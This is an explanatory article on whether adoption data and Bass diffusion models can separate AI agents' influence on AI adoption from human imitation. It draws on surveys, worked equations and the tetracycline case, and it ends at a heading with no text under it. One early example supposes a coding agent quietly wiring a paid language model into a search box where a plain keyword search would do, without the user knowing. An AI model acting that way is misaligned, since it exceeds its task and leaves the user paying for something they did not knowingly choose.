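# Whether adoption data could show AI systems driving their own deployment

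## The question and the standard model of how products spread

An AI agent is a program, usually a language model with access to tools, that carries out a task in several steps without a person directing each step. It can search the web, write and run code, fill in forms, and make purchases if its user allows it. Many of these tasks end with someone using software they did not use before, and some of that software is itself an AI product, so AI systems now play a part in the spread of AI. Fax machines helped each other spread by making other fax machines more useful, but AI systems can also recommend that people adopt a product.

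The usual explanation for rapid growth in a new product is that people copy each other. A firm sees a competitor using the product, or an employee hears about it from a friend, and this happens more often as the number of users grows. Marketing scholars' standard equation for this process is the Bass model, which anyone can fit to the figures on AI use that governments and universities regularly publish. The question is whether such data could separate adoption caused by AI agents from adoption caused by people copying one another. Adoption here means a person, firm or software project using a product for the first time.

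### How an agent can spread AI

An AI agent can recommend AI products. For example, a shop owner asks a chatbot how to keep up with customers' emails, and subscribes to the AI writing assistant it suggests. The chatbot only advises the owner, who decides whether to subscribe and pays for the subscription.

An AI system can build AI into the software it writes. For example, someone might ask a coding agent to add a search box to a company's website. A plain keyword search would do, but the agent writes code that sends each query to a language model, so the company pays a model maker for every search. The person who asked may never learn that the search box uses AI. This route has room to grow because some firms now use agents to build software they used to buy. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that in McKinsey's annual survey, 32% of respondents' organisations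 had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves. The figure doesn't show how much of that software contains AI, but it does mean that an agent can now make choices about a program's components that a software vendor used to make.

An AI agent can also buy AI services. For example, an office manager might give an agent a company card and ask it to get the weekly meetings written up. The agent compares the options, picks an AI transcription service over a human typist, and signs the company up.

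Agents' recommendations are recorded in chat logs, their integrations in code repositories and their purchases in payment records. Proposals to count these actions directly therefore rely on data from the platforms that hold those records.

### Starting an adoption and causing it

Adoption is agent-initiated when an AI agent took the step that started use, regardless of who wanted it. Adoption is agent-driven when it would not have happened at all, or at that time, without an AI system's recommendation or choice.

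Suppose the office manager had already chosen a transcription service because a colleague at another firm praised it, and only told the agent to open the account. The adoption is agent-initiated because the agent took the step that started use. But without the agent, the manager would have filled in the form by hand the same afternoon. The colleague's praise caused the adoption, which makes it ordinary imitation. In the shop owner's case, no agent opened an account or paid for anything, but the chatbot's advice drove the adoption if the owner would otherwise have kept answering emails unaided. A count of sign-ups by agents would include the manager's adoption and miss the shop owner's.

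Whether an adoption was agent-driven depends on what would have happened otherwise, which logs don't record. Finding out requires comparing adopters with similar people or firms who had no agent, or whose agent gave different advice. The words "or not then" in the definition cover adoptions that an agent only brought forward. If a friend would have told the shop owner about the writing assistant a year later, the chatbot made the adoption happen sooner but didn't add to the eventual number of users. On a chart, the adoption curve would rise earlier and reach the same ceiling.

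"Driving" here means causing, as when low interest rates drive house building. It doesn't imply that the AI wants or plans anything. If a chatbot names AI tools simply because its training data mentions them often, and people subscribe as a result, it has still driven adoption.

### Shifting brands and adding AI

An agent that replaces one company's language model with another's doesn't change how much AI is in use, though the switch matters a great deal to the companies involved and to anyone worried about competition. When people ask whether AI is driving its own deployment, they have in mind something closer to an agent increasing the amount of AI in use, for example by putting a language model where a keyword search would have gone.

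Payment data show that adoption of one provider's products can follow a very different path from AI adoption overall. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks which of its business customers pay AI companies. According to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, more than half of these customers were paying for AI by September 2026, after a steady rise since early 2023. OpenAI's share rose through most of 2025 and then levelled off. Anthropic's share accelerated sharply in early 2026, and Anthropic became the provider that the most businesses pay for.

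Some unknown part of Anthropic's growth in 2026 came from firms that were already paying OpenAI, so the Anthropic line alone overstates how fast AI adoption grew. Subtracting one company's line from the other's would not correct for this, because a business can pay several providers at once and is counted for each. Separating these firms from new adopters requires records for individual firms that show whether a new Anthropic customer had paid for any AI before. A preference among coding agents for one maker's products could produce a line like Anthropic's, but so could a better product or a lower price.

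Whether there is a new adoption also depends on what counts as the adopter. When the coding agent adds its AI search box at a company whose staff already use a chatbot, the number of software projects using AI rises, but the number of firms using AI does not, because the company was already an AI user.

### The Bass model

Frank Bass published the equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on the sales histories of eleven consumer durables. His basic assumption was that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many people have bought already. Let F be the share of all eventual adopters who have adopted by a given time t. Then:

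dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

The left side is the speed of spread, measured as the share of the market that adopts per year. On the right, (1 − F) is the share still without the product, since only they can adopt it for the first time. The bracket (p + qF) is the adoption rate, which statisticians call the hazard. It is roughly the chance that someone who has not yet adopted does so in the next period. The coefficient of innovation, p, does not depend on earlier adopters. It covers, for example, people who respond to an advertisement or look for a solution to a problem. The coefficient of imitation, q, is multiplied by F, so its contribution grows from zero at launch towards the full value of q as the market fills.

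*The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models of this family, also includes a version for individuals. In a market of m people, each new adopter raises every remaining person's adoption rate by q/m. "Imitation" in this version requires only that each adoption makes the next ones a little more likely, even if people never see or talk to each other.

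Averaged over many past products, p is about 0.03 and q is about 0.38, with time in years. In a market of 1,000 firms that will all eventually adopt, there is nobody to copy at launch, so firms adopt at a rate of 3% a year. Each adopter then adds 0.00038 to the yearly adoption rate of every firm still without the product. Once 460 firms have adopted, they together add about 0.175, almost six times the original 0.03.

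| Years since launch | Share that has adopted (F) | Adoption rate per year among the rest (p + qF) | New adopters per year, as a share of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 9% | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 23% | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| 6.2 | 46% | 20.5% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 65% | 27.8% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 81% | 33.9% | 6.3% |

The adoption rate keeps rising, but the flow of new adopters peaks and then falls because fewer firms remain to adopt. Expanded, the equation is dF/dt = p + (q − p)F − qF², a parabola in F that peaks at F = (q − p)/2q. With these values, the peak comes at 0.35/0.76, or 46% of eventual adopters. By the formula that Langrené and colleagues give, it occurs ln(q/p)/(p + q) = 2.54/0.41, or about 6.2 years, after launch. When q is smaller than p, the flow is greatest on the first day and declines afterward. *The Bass Model*, a teaching note for marketers by Lilien, Rangaswamy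 and De Bruyn, gives blockbuster films as the example.

Over the product's whole life, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, the innovation term accounts for about 21% of adoptions and the imitation term for the other 79%. The coefficient q picks up any influence that grows in step with the number of adopters, so the 79% may include buyers who didn't copy anyone. Lilien and colleagues therefore also give q a more neutral name, the coefficient of internal influence. Word of mouth grows in this way, and the advice of AI agents might too, if they recommend a product more often as more people use and write about it. An agent that recommended the product at the same rate from launch onwards would instead raise p. The original equation has no separate term for either kind of agent influence, though some of its many extensions might accommodate one.

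The model is well regarded because it often fits the data. In *Diffusion of New Products*, Mahajan, Muller and Bass (1995) call it an empirical generalization, a pattern that has recurred across many products, services and countries. This record somewhat overstates how well the model fits because, as Lilien and colleagues point out, most past data come from products that succeeded. They add that the basic version covers only first purchases and assumes that the product has no close competitors, the market's size is fixed, and anyone may come into contact with anyone else. AI products compete closely, so the basic equation suits AI as a whole better than it suits any one brand.

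The fixed market size makes survey results hard to interpret, because F is a share of eventual adopters, whereas a survey reports a share of all firms. Suppose a survey finds that 25% of firms use AI, and p and q have their average values. If every firm will eventually adopt AI, F is 0.25 and growth will keep accelerating for some time. If only 54% ever will, F is already 0.46 and growth is at its peak. For forecasting, Lilien and colleagues recommend estimating the ceiling separately, for instance from a survey of what people intend to buy, and using the sales figures to estimate only p and q.

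### What ordinary adoption data look like

The most frequent official figures on American firms come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes out to some 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) recounts that 3.7% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks when the Bureau first asked in September 2023, and that about 10% did by late 2025. The figure then jumped to about 18% because the Bureau changed the question in November 2025, from asking about AI in "producing goods or services" to asking about AI in any business function. A Bass curve fitted across that change without correcting for it would show a burst of adoption that didn't happen.

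Under the wider question, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the table of Census results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, maintained by the health-care consultancy Kent Applied. The latest figure, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, is 25.0%, but the wording had changed again by then. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) attributes the change to an executive order. The Bureau now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Averaging six surveys up to early October, Willison found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with between 21% and 24% of those with fewer than 50.

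Surveys of people give higher numbers. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports from a national tracker that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7% six months earlier. The same tracker put AI's share of all working hours at only 6.3%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts use at work or at home at 62% for the same month. The Pew Research Center found that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years before, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). However, one of the three surveys of work use that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows shows a recent decline.

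Surveys of executives give higher numbers still. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three American surveys from the end of 2025, which put AI use at 18% of firms, 41% of workers, and 78% when executives answer and firms are weighted by number of employees. Allen attributes most of the difference to who is counted. The three figures can all be roughly right because firms with 250 or more employees, the heaviest users of AI, make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56.2% of the workers.

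These surveys ask whether people or businesses use AI, but not who or what prompted them to. The tracker behind the 45.2% figure, from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, asks employed people "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The Census Bureau's core question is whether the business used AI in the last two weeks. A shop owner who subscribed on a chatbot's advice and one who copied the shop next door would both answer yes and be counted the same way.

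A supplement to the Census survey has more detailed questions about AI use in 15 business functions, training, workflow changes and firms' reasons for not using AI, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* proposes adding a question to the main monthly household survey about whether the employer provided the AI. That would separate tools workers found themselves from tools their company gave them, but it wouldn't show whether the company's choice came from a consultant, a rival's example or an AI agent.

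A survey can also record only the AI that its respondents know about. Allen notes that in the last Census surveys of 2025, 10% to 11% of respondents did not know whether their business used AI, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab warns that self-reports may miss AI embedded in other tools. The company with the new search box, whose manager asked only for a search function, could truthfully tell the Census Bureau that it knows of no AI in the business. The search box might show up in Ramp's payment records, since the company pays a model maker for each query. But the FRED Blog cautions that those records leave out free tools and AI features inside other software. If the company had bought the same search box ready-made from a software vendor, it would appear in neither the survey nor the payment records.

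## The case that diffusion models can detect agent-driven adoption

Surveys don't record what prompted an adoption, but Bass modellers have never relied on that information. Bass inferred how strongly buyers of consumer durables imitated existing owners from how sales changed as the number of owners grew. When later researchers suspected that prices, subsidies or news coverage also mattered, they added these to the equation and checked whether it fitted better. Modellers can argue that AI agents are one more influence of this kind, and that their effect will show up in adoption data once someone measures the agents' activity.

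### Prices, subsidies and other outside influences

Bass and two co-authors published the best-known extension, the generalized Bass model, in 1994. As Langrené and colleagues set it out, the model multiplies the adoption rate by a factor x(t), which depends on the percentage change in price and on other variables:

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)x(t)

When x is 1, this is the ordinary Bass model. The product with average coefficients reaches an adoption rate of 11.9% a year four years after launch. If a price cut or an advertising campaign raises x to 1.5 at that point, the rate rises to about 18%. When x returns to 1, growth falls back to its usual rate for that level of adoption, but there are now more adopters to copy than there would have been without the increase. Because x multiplies both p and q, a price cut in this model makes advertisements and friends' praise more effective in the same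 proportion.

Modellers can also use the factor to look for influences they have not measured. Bunea, Della Posta and colleagues (2019), in *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?*, fitted the model to solar installations in 26 countries between 1992 and 2016. They wrote the factor as 1 plus a "shock", which could be a constant boost for a limited period, a sudden boost that faded, or a boost that built up before fading. They added shocks one at a time and kept each only if it removed at least half of the variation still unexplained. The basic Bass model fitted poorly in essentially every country, but a word-of-mouth model with one to three shocks fitted well. In nearly every country, most of the growth came from large shocks after 2007, and in twelve countries these lasted less than a year on average.

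The result is encouraging for detecting agents in adoption data, because the model separated sudden pushes from slower growth through word of mouth. But it gave only the date, size and duration of each push, so Bunea and colleagues looked for explanations in each country's history. Subsidies were the most likely cause, but the oil price had also risen fivefold between 2000 and 2007, Japan's installations surged in 2013, two years after the Fukushima disaster, and Denmark's second wave came mostly from one public solar park. Explaining a shock in AI adoption after the release of a new agent would take the same kind of historical research, unless the modeller had a separate measure of what agents were doing.

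### Coefficients that change over time

The basic model holds p and q constant for the life of the product, but Kalman filtering lets them change over time. The filter starts with estimates of p, q and the market's size, and uses them to predict the next period's adoptions. It then compares the prediction with the real figure and adjusts the estimates, more if the data are reliable and less if they are noisy. Because the Bass equation is not linear, researchers usually use a version of the filter that approximates it with a straight line at each step. According to Langrené and colleagues, one such filter forecast adoption from period to period with significantly higher accuracy.

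Suppose a filter showed that q for AI products had stayed near 0.38 for two years and then climbed to 0.5 in the months after coding agents became widely available. A modeller would know that the old equation no longer fit the market, and roughly when it stopped fitting. The filter would not identify the cause, which might be agents, better products or managers talking more about AI.

Modellers can also specify why coefficients differ between places. Langrené and colleagues describe a 1989 model in which each country's p and q depend on measured features of its national culture. The share of workers who use agents could be another feature. The model would then estimate whether countries or industries with more agent use have higher coefficients, after controlling for the other features.

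### Populations that influence each other

The basic model treats everyone as a member of one crowd, but researchers have also split the market into groups with a separate equation for each. With individuals as group 1 and organisations as group 2, a simple version is:

dF₁/dt = (1 − F₁)(p₁ + q₁₁F₁ + q₁₂F₂)

dF₂/dt = (1 − F₂)(p₂ + q₂₁F₁ + q₂₂F₂)

The coefficient q₂₂ measures how much organisations copy each other, and q₂₁ measures how much use by individuals raises the adoption rate among organisations. If 60% of individuals have adopted and q₂₁ is 0.1, their use adds six percentage points to that annual rate.

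Influence between groups can also be negative. *Adoption as a Social Marker* (2015) extends the Bass model to groups that dislike each other, and finds that one group's adoption can delay or prevent the other's. *A Model for Innovation Diffusion with Intergroup Suppression* (Chakraborti, Husain and Whitmeyer, 2018) compares such a model with tablet use in eight countries from 2012 to 2016, and finds that the relationship between use among under-25s and over-55s fit the model. A model for AI agents should therefore allow for the possibility that people avoid a product because chatbots keep promoting it.

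AI agents could be one of the populations. Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, tested how readily language models adopt something that others have adopted. They took two experiments in which people had chosen between energy policies or between messaging apps, knowing how many of their peers supported or used each one. They gave the same choices to five language models, each prompted to answer as a particular participant. They used the answers to estimate an adoption threshold, the fraction of others who must adopt before the chooser does. The models' thresholds were lower than people's in both experiments.

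Feng and colleagues next simulated how the policies and apps would spread through 18 real social networks if agents with these thresholds replaced some of the people. When agents based on GPT-3.5, an old model, made up 20% of a network, 2.22 times as many members switched to a new messaging app as in a network of people only. Support for an energy policy rose by a factor of only 1.14. The language models were role-playing survey respondents, not spending a firm's money, so the size of the effect may not carry over to purchases of AI. Still, the experiment gives modellers a reason to expect that handing decisions to agents would change the course of adoption, and a way to estimate by how much.

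### Adding a term for agents

The simplest way to include agents in the Bass model is to add their influence to the adoption rate:

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF + rA)

Here A is a measure of agent activity, and r is how much the adoption rate rises for each unit of A. For example, A might be the share of firms without AI whose managers use a chatbot privately that recommended an AI product to them during the year. The coefficient r would then be the increase in the yearly adoption rate if the managers of every firm without AI received such a recommendation.

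A has to measure something that comes before the decision to adopt, such as advice given or options proposed. If A were the number of accounts that agents open, the same adoptions would appear on both sides of the equation, and r would be positive even if agents had persuaded nobody. The office manager who had already chosen a transcription service and told an agent to sign up would count as evidence of the agent's influence.

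Suppose that p = 0.01, q = 0.4 and r = 0.5, that 20% of eventual adopters have adopted, and that A = 0.1.

| Source of adoption | Calculation | Adoption rate per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of earlier adopters | p | 0.01 | 7% |
| Imitation | qF = 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.08 | 57% |
| Agents | rA = 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 | 36% |
| Total | p + qF + rA | 0.14 | 100% |

Since 80% of the market has yet to adopt, new adopters arrive at a rate of 0.8 × 0.14, or 11.2% of the market a year. Without agents the figure would be 7.2%. The coefficients are invented, but if every firm eventually adopts, an F of 20% is within the range of the Census Bureau's recent figures for American firms.

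The 36% applies to a single moment. If agent activity stays at 0.1, 45% of the market has adopted two years later, compared with 37% if agents had stopped at the start. Some of the additional adopters copied firms that agents had persuaded. Half the market has adopted after 2.4 years instead of 3.2. The equation assumes that everyone in the market eventually adopts, so agents in this model can only make adoption happen sooner. To represent agents persuading firms that would otherwise never have used AI, the modeller would also have to make the size of the market depend on A.

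Adding the term rA suits an agent that suggests a product its user had not considered. An agent that makes it easier to sign up for a product the user already wants is more like a price cut, and belongs in the factor x(t) of the generalized model. The added term can produce adoption when a product has almost no users to copy, whereas the multiplying factor adds little adoption until p or qF is sizeable.

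### What it takes to estimate r

The adoption rate is the flow of new adopters divided by the share of the market that remains, and in this model it equals p + qF + rA. A modeller who has data on both F and A can therefore estimate p, q and r by regression, but only if A varies separately from F.

Imagine two industries in which 20% of firms have adopted AI. Agent activity, A, is 0.1 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and firms adopt at rates of 0.14 and 0.24. If p and q are the same in both industries, the extra 0.2 of agent activity accounts for the extra 0.10 in the adoption rate, so r is 0.10/0.2 = 0.5. Imitation can't explain the difference, because firms in both industries have the same share of adopters to copy. But if A rose in proportion to F everywhere, the data would give only the combined effect of agents and imitation, and fitting the model could attribute all of it to q.

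A study of Twitter shows that the method can work with real data. *Modeling the adoption of innovations in the presence of geographic and media influences* (Toole, Cha and González, 2011) used the sign-up dates and home cities of the first 3.5 million American users, and modelled the 408 cities with at least 1,000 of these users. In its simulation, people joined either because friends had joined or, with probability αM in each period, because of the media. M was the volume of Google News stories about Twitter, scaled to a maximum of 1, and α corresponds to the r used for agents.

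News coverage of Twitter was close to zero for two years while the number of users grew by word of mouth, so M and F varied separately. A simulation with word of mouth alone matched the early growth but fell far short from about the 120th week, when the press began covering Twitter. With the news figures included and α set at 0.15, the simulation reproduced the national curve. Toole and colleagues concluded that the media accounted for at least half of the new users, especially in the later stages.

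The precedent also shows the method's weaknesses. Toole and colleagues chose α to make the simulated curve match the real one, so anything else that began to draw people to Twitter around the 120th week would have counted as media influence. They also found that coverage grew faster than the number of users once Twitter was popular, so the press was partly responding to adoption. AI agents may well respond to adoption too, since they learn about products from what people write. Modellers of AI adoption would need a period or a group of firms in which adoption grew while agents did little, like Twitter's two quiet years.

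### What agents' influence should look like in the data

If the agent term is right, adoption should speed up abruptly when a widely used agent is released or begins to recommend AI products. If a release doubled A in the worked case from 0.1 to 0.2, the adoption rate would immediately rise from 0.14 to 0.19, and new adopters would rise from 11.2% to 15.2% of the market a year. In the Bass model, imitation can't produce such a jump because it depends on the total number of adopters, which grows gradually. For imitation to add the same 0.05, adoption would have to climb from 20% to 32.5%, which would take about a year.

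Conversely, if a company withdraws an agent, or an industry's regulator forbids its use, A should fall and the adoption rate should drop immediately. The part of the rate that comes from imitation should not change, because existing adopters are still there to copy.

A jump in adoption on the day of a release would still be weak evidence by itself. A major agent's release also brings news coverage and often a better or cheaper product, and each of these can raise adoption without the agent recommending anything. A larger jump in industries or regions where people used agents more would be stronger evidence, since news coverage reaches everyone. But firms that use agents heavily may also be the quickest to respond to any news about AI, so a modeller would want to check that they had not responded just as strongly to earlier releases of models that could not act as agents.

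### A two-population model of AI adoption

*The Heterogeneous Diffusion of AI* (Wang, Yi and Harting, 2026) is the most relevant attempt to fit a model of this family to AI. It starts from the observation that individuals adopt AI much faster than organisations do. Its extended Bass model treats the two as separate populations that can influence each other, and divides each into types that adopt at different speeds. The model also lets barriers to adoption weaken over time and productivity gains feed back into adoption. Wang and colleagues estimated the basic coefficients from surveys covering 45 countries between 2020 and 2025, then calibrated the full model and simulated ten years of adoption.

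They found that the strongest accelerator across countries was the influence of individual use on organisations, represented by q₂₁ in the equations above. In the simulation, the slowest type of firm took 5.2 years longer than the fastest to reach 50% adoption, which accounts for most of the six-year gap between large and small firms in the real data. The model projects that half of all organisations will be using AI by 2029 and 74% by 2033.

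Modellers who say that diffusion models can separate one influence from another have in mind results such as the effect of individuals on organisations. There are good reasons to think that employees do bring AI into firms. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of nearly 10,000 employees to distinguish adoption that employers lead from adoption that employees begin informally. But an employee who uses a chatbot may propose that the firm buy an AI product because the chatbot suggested it. The coefficient for individuals' influence would then combine the effect of the chatbot's advice with the effect of the employee's own enthusiasm.

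Wang and colleagues could not detect imitation within either group, which is surprising because the standard version of their model attributes most adoption to imitation. Firms may still influence each other, since the panel covers only two years and so has very few changes per country from which to estimate a coefficient. An experiment described in UCLA Anderson Review found direct evidence of imitation. Researchers told a random half of a group of firms how many of their domestic and foreign peers had adopted AI. Those firms later expected to devote 10.13% of their investment to AI over the next year, compared with 8.33% among firms that had received no information. These are plans, not purchases, but the random assignment makes it clear that the information caused the difference. If two years of data from 45 countries can fail to show imitation that is readily detected in an experiment,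 a panel of the same length could also fail to show the influence of agents.

### No published fit with an agent term

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a diffusion model that has a separate term for AI agents' influence and is fitted to adoption data. Quantitative models of AI's spread are rare. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) calls the literature "surprisingly underdeveloped" and lists only a handful, including a Bass model of AI patents, a study of adoption at one American university, and an epidemic-style model of more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. As the paper describes them, none treats AI as an influence on its own adoption.

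In many "agent-based" diffusion studies, the agents are simulated people or firms that follow simple rules, not AI systems. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, by Alpay and Alpay (2025), does concern AI agents, but it models how people come to use them, as the sum of a novelty effect that fades and a usefulness effect that grows. Feng and colleagues come closer to the question by simulating networks, but they list measuring the effect on real platforms as future work.

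This model has not been fitted, more because data are scarce than because the equation is difficult, since it needs only one extra coefficient. The Twitter study used Google's public count of news stories, but no comparable public series records how often AI agents recommend AI products to non-users in each industry.

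## The case that adoption curves alone cannot tell

Without a public record of what agents recommend, anyone looking for their influence has to work from the adoption curve. But human imitation and agents' advice can produce exactly the same curve. When they do, collecting adoption data for longer won't help, because both explanations would still fit it equally well.

### How the agent term disappears into imitation

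In the Bass model with an agent term, agents add rA to the adoption rate, where A is their activity and r is its effect. Suppose that agents become more active in step with adoption, so that A = kF for some constant k. The adoption rate is then:

p + qF + rkF = p + (q + rk)F

This is the ordinary Bass model again, with q + rk in place of q. If q = 0.4, r = 0.5 and k = 0.5, the curve is exactly that of a product with no agents and a coefficient of imitation of 0.65. Fitting the model gives the sum, 0.65, and no information about how it divides. With p = 0.01, all three markets below have the same adoption curve:

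| Imitation (q) | Agents (rk) | Years until half the market adopts | Years if agents had never given advice | Share of all adoptions due to the agent term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0% |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 6.4 | 9.1 | 36% |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 6.4 | 22.6 | 79% |

A government ban on agents recommending AI would have changed nothing in the first market and delayed the halfway point by 16 years in the third. Nobody could tell from an adoption curve which of these markets it came from.

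There are two reasons to expect agent activity to follow adoption fairly closely. Agents learn about products from what people write, and they are AI products themselves, so as AI spreads, more of them give advice. A delay makes little difference in the early years. While adoption grows by a steady percentage, last year's adoption is a fixed fraction of this year's, so agent activity that responds to last year's adoption is still proportional to this year's.

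Exact proportionality is an extreme case. If A and F only move closely together, and someone has measured both, a regression can in principle separate their effects. But when two explanatory variables have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of each coefficient is about seven times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. The modeller would need about fifty times as much data to get the same precision.

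If nobody has measured A, the two explanations can fit equally well even without proportionality. For any adoption curve, a modeller can choose any q low enough that p + qF never exceeds the observed adoption rate. Subtracting p + qF from the observed rate at each date and dividing the remainder by r then gives a history of agent activity that makes the model fit perfectly. The modeller could therefore decide in advance how much adoption to attribute to agents and always find a history to match. This is as much a problem for people who believe that agents drive adoption as for people who doubt it.

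### The tetracycline precedent

Something similar happened in research on tetracycline, an antibiotic that the drug company Lederle launched in November 1953. Three sociologists, Coleman, Katz and Menzel, studied its spread among doctors in four small Illinois cities. Interviewers asked 228 doctors to name up to three colleagues they discussed medical practice with and up to three they went to for advice. Prescription records showed when each of 125 general practitioners first prescribed the drug. Their book, *Medical Innovation* (1966), became a standard demonstration of social contagion, in which people adopt something because others around them have.

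*Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) reanalyzed the data and added information on Lederle's marketing, which the book had left out. Lederle had budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the drug's first year, about two a week. Over the same period, it placed 26 advertisements in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, and its sales representatives called on doctors everywhere. "We swamped them with Achromycin," one representative recalled, using Lederle's brand name for the drug. In the original interviews, 52% of adopters named a sales representative as their first source of information about the drug, and 10% named a colleague. The original study had begun as research on advertising for Pfizer, a rival drug company.

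Van den Bulte and Lilien had complete data on 121 doctors, 105 of whom adopted tetracycline within 17 months. For each month, they estimated how a remaining doctor's chance of adopting depended on age, the number of journals received, other personal characteristics, and the share of relevant colleagues who had already adopted. They defined relevant colleagues either as those a doctor had named or as those with similar connections, whom the doctor might see as rivals. For each definition they used their own measure and one the sociologist Ronald Burt had constructed earlier, which gave four models. They then ran the four models again with advertising included, measured as the number of pages tetracycline's makers had bought in three widely read medical magazines, with the effect fading by 25% a month.

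| Colleagues who might influence the doctor | Contagion coefficient without advertising | Contagion coefficient with advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Those the doctor named | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| Those the doctor named (Burt's measure) | 1.18 | 0.53 |
| Those with similar connections | 0.98 | −0.44 |
| Those with similar connections (Burt's measure) | 0.81 | 0.03 |

All four coefficients in the first column are statistically significant, although 0.64 is significant only at the lenient 10% level. They imply that a doctor's odds of adopting were two to three times as high if all relevant colleagues had adopted as if none had. None in the second column is significant. A model with advertising and no contagion fits about as well as the models with both. Lederle's advertising and doctors' exposure to adopters rose together, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.80, so leaving out the advertising made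 its effect look like the influence of colleagues.

The reanalysis is less convincing as proof that doctors ignored each other. The advertising figures change from month to month but are the same for every doctor, so any other influence that built up over the same months could also have removed the contagion effect. The interviews also suggest colleagues mattered late in the decision, since 28% of adopters named a colleague as their final source of information and only 5% named a sales representative. Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledge that their model does not separate hearing about a drug from judging it, and that it could miss a moderate effect of this kind. Their firmer finding is that the evidence for contagion had come from timing. Within any one month, doctors with more adopters among their colleagues were not significantly more likely to adopt.

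If agents' advice has grown along with the number of users, a Bass model of AI adoption that leaves out agents can overstate how much users imitate one another, as the early tetracycline studies did with doctors by leaving out drug marketing. Its estimate of imitation will look just as plausible as theirs did.

The parallel is imperfect because Lederle planned its campaign before any doctor had adopted the drug, so its advertising can reasonably be treated as an outside cause. But an agent that recommends a product because thousands of users have praised it online is partly passing on those users' influence. Adding agent activity to the model could then make human imitation disappear from the results, even though it was working through the agents.

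The decisions also differed. Tetracycline closely resembled antibiotics that doctors already prescribed, and they could soon see whether it worked. A firm choosing an AI system often knows much less about what it will get, and has more reason to look at what other firms are doing. In the experiment that UCLA Anderson Review described, firms planned more AI investment after learning how many of their peers had adopted AI. So it would be surprising if imitation disappeared from a model of AI adoption as it did from the tetracycline models.

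Finally, Van den Bulte and Lilien could count advertising pages in library copies of journals decades later, except in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, because librarians had removed its advertising supplements before binding. But agents' advice is in private logs. Researchers who got access to those logs would have better data than page counts, because they could see which users received which advice.

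### S-curves without any influence

The combined figure, q + rk, may not measure influence of any sort, although the argument so far has assumed that it does. An S-shaped curve can also arise without any influence if people differ in how ready they are to adopt.

Van den Bulte and Lilien mention a simple case in which a product's price falls steadily and the maximum that each buyer would pay follows a bell curve. Suppose an AI service costs $100 a month at launch and gets $10 cheaper each year. The maximum that firms would pay averages $60, with a standard deviation of $15. Adoption reaches 2% of firms after one year, 9% after two, 25% after three, 50% after four, 75% after five and 91% after six. Growth is slow, then fast, then slow again, although each firm considers only the price. Fitting a Bass curve to these figures would give a q of about 1.1, nearly three times the historical average,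 even though no firm imitated another.

The price example produces a curve that closely resembles Bass's. Bemmaor (1994), in *Modelling the Diffusion of New Durable Goods*, showed that the Bass curve itself can come from a mixture of consumers with different propensities to buy. Bemmaor and Lee (2001), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, give the formulas. The chance that a particular buyer has bought by time t is:

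(1 − e^(−bt)) × e^(−ηe^(−bt))

Here b is the same for everyone, and η (the Greek letter eta) measures a buyer's reluctance. A buyer with η = 0 adopts at the constant rate b. A more reluctant buyer starts at a lower rate, which climbs towards b as time passes. If reluctance follows an exponential distribution with mean β, so that most buyers have little of it and a few have a great deal, then averaging over the whole population gives:

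F(t) = (1 − e^(−bt)) / (1 + βe^(−bt))

This is exactly the solution of the Bass equation, with b = p + q and β = q/p. For the average product, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, b is 0.41 and β is 12.7. A buyer with no reluctance has a 50% chance of having bought within 1.7 years, and a buyer with average reluctance has the same chance within 7.3 years. Here the ratio q/p is just the average buyer's reluctance, though a Bass modeller would read it as the strength of imitation relative to independent adoption.

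The derivation does require reluctant buyers to become readier over time, but falling prices or a better product would be enough to cause this, and AI has had plenty of both. Bemmaor and Lee also fitted a more general version, in which reluctance can follow other distributions, to twelve past innovations. Its average error was about a quarter smaller than the Bass model's. The Bass model's good fit is therefore poor evidence for imitation, though the smaller error doesn't prove that differences between buyers are the right explanation, because an extra coefficient usually improves a fit.

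### Estimates that move as data arrive

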